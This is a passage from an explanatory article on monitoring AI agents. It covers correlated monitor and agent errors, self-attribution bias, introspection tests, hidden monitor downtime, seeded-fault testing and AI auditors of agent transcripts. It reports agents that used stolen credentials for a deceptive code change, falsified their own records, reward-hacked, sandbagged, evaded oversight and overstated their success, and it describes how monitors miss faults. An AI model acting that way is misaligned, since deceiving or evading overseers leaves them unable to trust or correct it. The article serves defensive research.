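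Both studies used models that are now well over a year old and relied mostly on exam-style questions with known answers. They show that models' errors are far from independent, but they do not establish how often a current monitor would overlook the same misbehaviour as a current agent.

### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

More recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents doing the whole task in place of the students. Each of 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

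The agents did well individually, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

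Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains them. If the maximum radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

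Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. However, the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum, because voting had removed nearly all the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

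### A model that checks its own work

A developer can use the agent as its own monitor by asking it to rate what it has just done. This takes little extra computation because the agent has already processed the conversation. But the agent's errors as a monitor are very similar to its errors as a controller, and the way the developer asks the question can make this problem worse.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks such as fixing software and handling a company's email. Each model rated the same action both when it was presented for review in a new conversation and when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

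The models tended to be more lenient when they rated their work in the same conversation where they had produced it. In a test on software fixes, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model rated a fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own fix in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The chance of ranking a broken fix above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to as much as 11%. The models were more lenient mainly toward broken fixes, which a monitor is supposed to catch.

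Some of the changes were extreme. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. In one of the software tests, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it had written the code itself, after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Giving one model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

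Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias came mostly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A developer who tests a monitor on another model's work may therefore miss this bias. In the software test, the AUROC for another model's fixes was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as the monitor's own.

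Moving the action to a new conversation is easy and worked very well on these tasks. It removes the leniency but not the errors that come from the model's knowledge and training. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent that works for days is unknown.

### Can a model notice a fault inside itself?

A model that monitors itself might notice something unusual in its own processing, which is a possible advantage over an outside check. Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and on a control text, and used the difference as a signal for capitals, or shouting. They then added this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

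Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected the injection and named the idea about 20% of the time. Sometimes they did so before the injection had affected anything they had written, so they could not have worked it out from their own text. This is evidence that a model can have some access to its internal state. But the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable". A monitor with the same detection rate would miss about four out of five faults, and the models reached 20% only when the researchers injected the idea at the most favourable layer and strength.

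The false alarm rate looks better. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in regular use reported one. But 100 trials are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a monitor that runs constantly. A model with a false alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 trials.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is more worrying for self-monitoring. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model normally called it an accident. When the researchers also injected the idea of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it said the word was intentional. The model had apparently judged the output by comparing it with its earlier internal state, so corrupting that state kept it from detecting the error.

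A real fault could do the same if it changed both what the model does and the internal state it consults afterwards. A separate monitor could still compare the model's activations with recordings of normal operation, which the fault had not affected. The best models in these experiments date from 2025, and the more capable ones generally did better, so newer models may be more reliable. They would still need a reference that the fault could not change.

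### When checking is easier than doing

The best argument for using a similar model as a monitor is that the monitor's task is often easier than the controller's. In the circle problem, a program that answers "yes" can also output a circle, such as one with its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The monitor then only has to measure the distance from the centre to each of the three points. It doesn't need a formula for finding the smallest circle, so it can catch a mistake in a formula that it would have used itself. Similarly, a model that can't write a correct program may still detect that the program fails a test.

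The evidence supports this up to a point. A model that reviewed its own fixes in a new conversation separated the good ones from the bad ones almost perfectly, so it must have been able to recognise mistakes that it had not avoided while writing. Majority votes also improved reliability for both students and AI agents, even though every program solved the whole problem rather than an easier one.

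The advantage disappears when the monitor has to redo the controller's work. If a program answers "no, the points don't fit", it has no circle to show, and a monitor that recomputes the answer may use the same wrong formula. Similarity had a clear effect in Goel and colleagues' tests, where the judges had no solution to compare the answers with and had to rely on their own knowledge. The team expects that similarity may still matter when checking is easier, partly because a judge may score solutions higher if they are written in its own style.

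Some of the most important checks on an AI agent are among the harder ones. A monitor can easily verify that an agent deleted a file, but to decide whether the user's instructions permitted the deletion, it has to interpret those instructions, as the agent had to. If both models learned from similar data to read such instructions generously, the monitor will approve the deletion for the same reason the agent carried it out.

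A monitor similar to the controller is therefore still worth having, especially for results it can test or measure, but its approval is weaker evidence than an independent monitor's. The difference depends on the pair of models and the task. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it judges.

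## Testing a monitor when nobody checks its verdicts

Testing a monitor on questions with known answers shows how good it is on the day of the test, but it can break the next day without any sign. A monitor that is broken or, as in the Hugging Face incident, not running raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor while the controller is healthy.

False alarms can help reveal that a monitor has stopped working. Suppose a monitor normally averages one false alarm a day, at random times. If it raises none for a week, something has probably changed, because a working monitor would be that quiet only about once in 1,100 weeks. For a monitor that averages one false alarm in ten years, a silent week is normal. The rarer a monitor's false alarms are, the longer it can be broken before its silence looks unusual.

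### How long a monitor stays broken

Engineers who design emergency equipment for industrial plants have the same problem. In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a storage tank with a separate shutdown system to stop it overfilling. If the shutdown valve seizes, nobody knows until the tank is about to overflow or someone tests the valve. They call the time between the failure and its discovery "unknown unavailability".

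Suppose that hidden faults arise in a monitor at a constant rate of r per hour, and that someone tests it every T hours, finds any fault and repairs it at once. The chance that the monitor is broken t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt while rt is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to about rT just before the next, so on average

share of time broken ≈ rT / 2.

With one fault per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, the results are:

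| Time between tests | Share of time broken |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.012% |
| One month | 0.37% |
| One year | 4.4% |
| No tests during a ten-year mission | 33% |

(The last figure uses the exact formula, because rt is no longer small after ten years. By the end of that mission, the monitor is more likely to be broken than working.)

These figures are the lowest share of faults a monitor can miss. A monitor that catches 99.9% of faults when it works will still miss more than 4% of them if it is broken 4.4% of the time. With a second monitor of the same kind, either can raise the alarm. If their faults are independent and both are tested yearly, both are broken at once only (rT)²/3 of the time, or 0.26%. But if a tenth of monitor faults disable both at once, for instance through a common power supply, the figure rises to about 0.65%, two thirds of it from these shared faults.

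The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If a daily self-test can't detect one in ten faults, those faults remain for the rest of the mission. Over ten years, the monitor is then broken about 4% of the time, hardly better than with a complete test once a year. If the monitor's design prevents it from detecting some fault of the controller, that defect is present from the start, and repeating a test that doesn't include that fault won't reveal it, however short the interval.

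### What seeded faults prove

A useful test has to make the monitor raise an alarm. Checking only that the monitor is running would miss an alarm threshold set to infinity. The usual method is to seed a fault, for example by feeding the monitor a recorded faulty output instead of the controller's real one. The correct verdict is then known in advance, so an onboard program can run the test without a human judge. During the test, the program has to suppress the monitor's normal response, such as landing a drone, and it has to restore that response afterwards so that the protection still works.

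If a monitor misses a fraction p of faults, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor detects 300 faults without a miss, its miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 detections without a miss. The faults have to be separate random examples, because a monitor that always gives the same answer to the same input will catch a recorded fault every time if it catches it once.

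The bound also applies only to faults like the seeded ones, and this restriction can matter more than n. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful actions, depending on how the testers produced the examples. If a developer had happened to use the easiest kind, of which the monitor misses 0.2%, it would have had a 55% chance of catching 300 in a row. The developer could then have reported a miss rate below 1% for a monitor that misses nearly a quarter of another kind. Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, concludes that developers need a separate argument for why their test cases are informative about real use, and that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one.

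Test transcripts are hard to make realistic. Anthropic had a language model compare artificial test transcripts with real ones from its coding agent and pick the more realistic. The model picked the artificial transcript 4.6% of the time. Giving the AI that generated the tests access to real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. The rate would be about 50% if the judging model couldn't tell the transcripts apart. A monitor may therefore catch a fault that testers planted partly because the transcript looks staged.

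### A hundred seeded errors and no findings

Seeded faults are most useful when a system fails on all of them. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an early-stage AI system for auditing company accounts. The system, which is the controller here, looked for errors in bundles of ten invoices, purchase orders, bank statements and other documents from fictional manufacturers. The researchers seeded one error in each of 100 bundles, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. They also ran the system on a clean version of each bundle and on 20 more clean bundles, for a total of 220 runs.

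The researchers knew of two defects in the system. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the part meant to compare each document with others never received the others. As a result, the system reported no findings for any document and passed every comparison. Those verdicts would have been correct for a company with honest accounts, so such a company might have used the system for years without noticing that it checked nothing.

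The monitors examined the system's processing records instead of its verdicts. A simple rule that checked whether the document supported the extracted data raised about 46 alarms in every run and exposed the invoice defect. But the alarms looked the same whether or not a bundle contained a seeded error. Boston and colleagues explain that the defect masked the errors, because a program that reads a bank statement as an invoice produces similar nonsense whether or not the statement is correct. They recommend deploying monitors early to find structural defects like this one, and looking for individual errors only after fixing them. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one system whose defects the researchers knew in advance.

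Sorting alarms automatically worked less well in the study. Fixed severity rules sent 243 of the 10,453 alarms to people. About nine tenths of these, 220 alarms, were false reports from another monitor, which said once in every run that half of the listed documents were missing. The simulator had counted hidden macOS files as documents, which doubled the total from 10 to 20. The rules sent all 10,057 alarms about the invoice defect, which was real, to automatic tracking, so people relying on the sorted list would have seen none of them.

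### AI agents that read the records of AI agents

Investigators now also use AI to read records when there are too many for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. They call these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors and expect that others remain.

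Using a second monitor to check the first can make an error worse, as happened in one case from the incident. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no specific case of lying.

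Narrow questions were easier to check. To find out whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but people could not have read all the material in the time available.

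To measure how reliable such auditors are, researchers need transcripts that people have already labelled. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, of which people had reviewed 2,690. The examples of reward hacking arose naturally. METR found no natural examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can), so it instructed a model to sandbag and then had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. The sandbagging examples are therefore seeded faults, and METR warns that they are often obvious. METR considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

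In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. In an unattended system, such a refusal could go unnoticed if the software treats a missing verdict as a pass.

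A 5% false alarm rate is high for real traffic. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of oversight in about 2% and severe overstatements of success in about another 2%. If an auditor with a 5% false alarm rate reads 10,000 sessions and catches 80% of the cases of a fault that occurs in 2% of them, it raises 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a somewhat better ratio for Hall and Thompson's study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

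Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where nearly every case matters, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms without identifying them. If a is the share of sessions flagged, f the false alarm rate and d the share of faults caught, then

share of faulty sessions = (a − f) / (d − f).

If an auditor has a false alarm rate f of 5% and a detection rate d of 80%, and it flags 6.5% of sessions, then 2% of sessions are faulty. But f and d are estimated from labelled data. If the false alarm rate has risen to 6% since it was last measured, the same 6.5% means that only 0.7% are faulty. When faults are rare, even estimating the average fault rate requires someone to check verdicts occasionally.

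Tests on single transcripts also leave out faults that show up only across several transcripts. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge that reads one transcript at a time will miss these faults, and that giving an agent the whole collection does not scale.

### Who monitors the monitor

If a second monitor checks the first, something has to check the second. Adding more similar language models doesn't solve this, because none of them will catch an error they all make. But the chain can end, because each check can be simpler than the one before. For example, a monitor needs judgement to decide whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, but a timer and a few lines of code can check whether the monitor raised an alarm within one second of a deliberately introduced fault.

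The chain can stop wherever people have good reason to trust a result without yet another monitor:

| Stopping point | What it can settle | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A component simple enough to verify | Whether a fixed rule was met | The rule covers the faults that matter |
| A measured physical outcome | Whether the result was good | Sound sensors that the controller can't influence |
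| A delayed human audit | Whether a judgement was right | Intact records, and time to act on the answer |

Of these, only a simple component can act before the harm occurs. It may even be free of design faults, as Littlewood and Rushby hoped their backup channel would be, but its hardware can still break, so it needs its own tests.

A physical outcome reveals the monitor's misses as well as the controller's faults. If the temperature passes its limit without an alarm, the monitor has missed something, even if its own records show no problem. But this evidence arrives only after the fault has had an effect. A temperature sensor stuck at a value within the limit also fails silently, so the formula rT/2 applies to it too.

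Unlike seeded faults, a human audit can measure how often the monitor misses the faults that actually occur. Suppose people examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions that the monitor approved and find nothing wrong. By the same 3/n rule, fewer than about 0.1% of all approved decisions are faulty, including faults nobody had thought of, as long as the reviewers judge correctly. For a bound of one in 100,000, they would have to examine 300,000 decisions. For satellites, late labels from the ground serve as this kind of audit. A broken monitor stays in service until the audit, so the audit's delay adds to T.

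An AI agent may also change its behaviour or its records when it expects an audit. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model and finds that even rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditors will pick. Under stricter auditing, the misconduct that still happens is better hidden. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce what the agent gains by cheating instead of auditing more, for instance by giving credit for stopping when a task is impossible.

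The condition about evidence is demanding. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified some of their recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they note that a successful enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. An auditor who arrives months later needs a copy of the records that the controller could never alter.

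Some tasks, such as describing an unfamiliar landscape with a language model on a distant probe, have none of the three stopping points. No short program can verify the description, no sensor measures whether it is right, and nobody on Earth can answer in time. Seeded faults can still show that the monitor catches the kinds of fault the engineers chose before launch. A second, different monitor adds some evidence, but the miss rate for other kinds of fault is unknown. The remaining protection has to come from limits that don't depend on detection, such as restricting what the model can change. monika_j and Hobbhahn leave sandboxes and blocked actions out of their claims about monitoring for AI companies, but on such a probe these limits would matter more than the monitor.

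### When the threshold follows the controller

When a monitor runs for years, sensors age and the surroundings change. If its reference never changes, false alarms accumulate. Designers may therefore let it recalibrate on recent data, but without verified labels it can't distinguish a harmless change from a controller that is slowly getting worse.

Suppose a monitor compares each run's residual with the average of the previous 100 runs and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations. The controller deteriorates so that the residual grows by 0.01 standard deviations per run:

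| Run | Average residual above the original level | Average residual above the previous 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

With the original reference, the residual would pass the threshold on average by run 300. The recalibrating monitor's average rises with the residual, about 50 runs behind, so the gap between them never grows. Random variation would still cause an alarm about once in 230 runs, compared with once in 740 for a healthy controller, but alarms would be no more frequent at run 1,000 than at run 200.

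Recalibrating only on runs that raised no alarm helps little, because nearly all the runs this filter is meant to exclude pass it, and the monitor still learns from them. Adjusting the threshold to flag a fixed share of decisions is worse, because the alarm rate then contains no information about the controller. A monitor set to flag the most suspicious 1% of decisions will flag 1% whether the controller is excellent or failing.

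Comparing runs with each other can't expose a defect that was present from the start, like the drone's crooked compass. One of Boston and colleagues' statistical monitors compared each run with all the others, excluding the run itself so that its own data wouldn't mask its deviation. This helps detect a single odd run, but not the invoice defect, which was present in all 220 runs.

Designers can keep the original reference running beside the updated one and limit how far the two may diverge. They can also repeat the seeded tests after each recalibration. Suppose the engineers in the example stored a faulty output whose residual was five standard deviations above the original level. The monitor catches it at first, but after about 240 runs its threshold has risen past that residual, and the monitor fails the test. The stored output must not change between tests. If the test program adds five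 standard deviations to whatever the controller now produces, the monitor will pass as easily at run 1,000 as on the first day.
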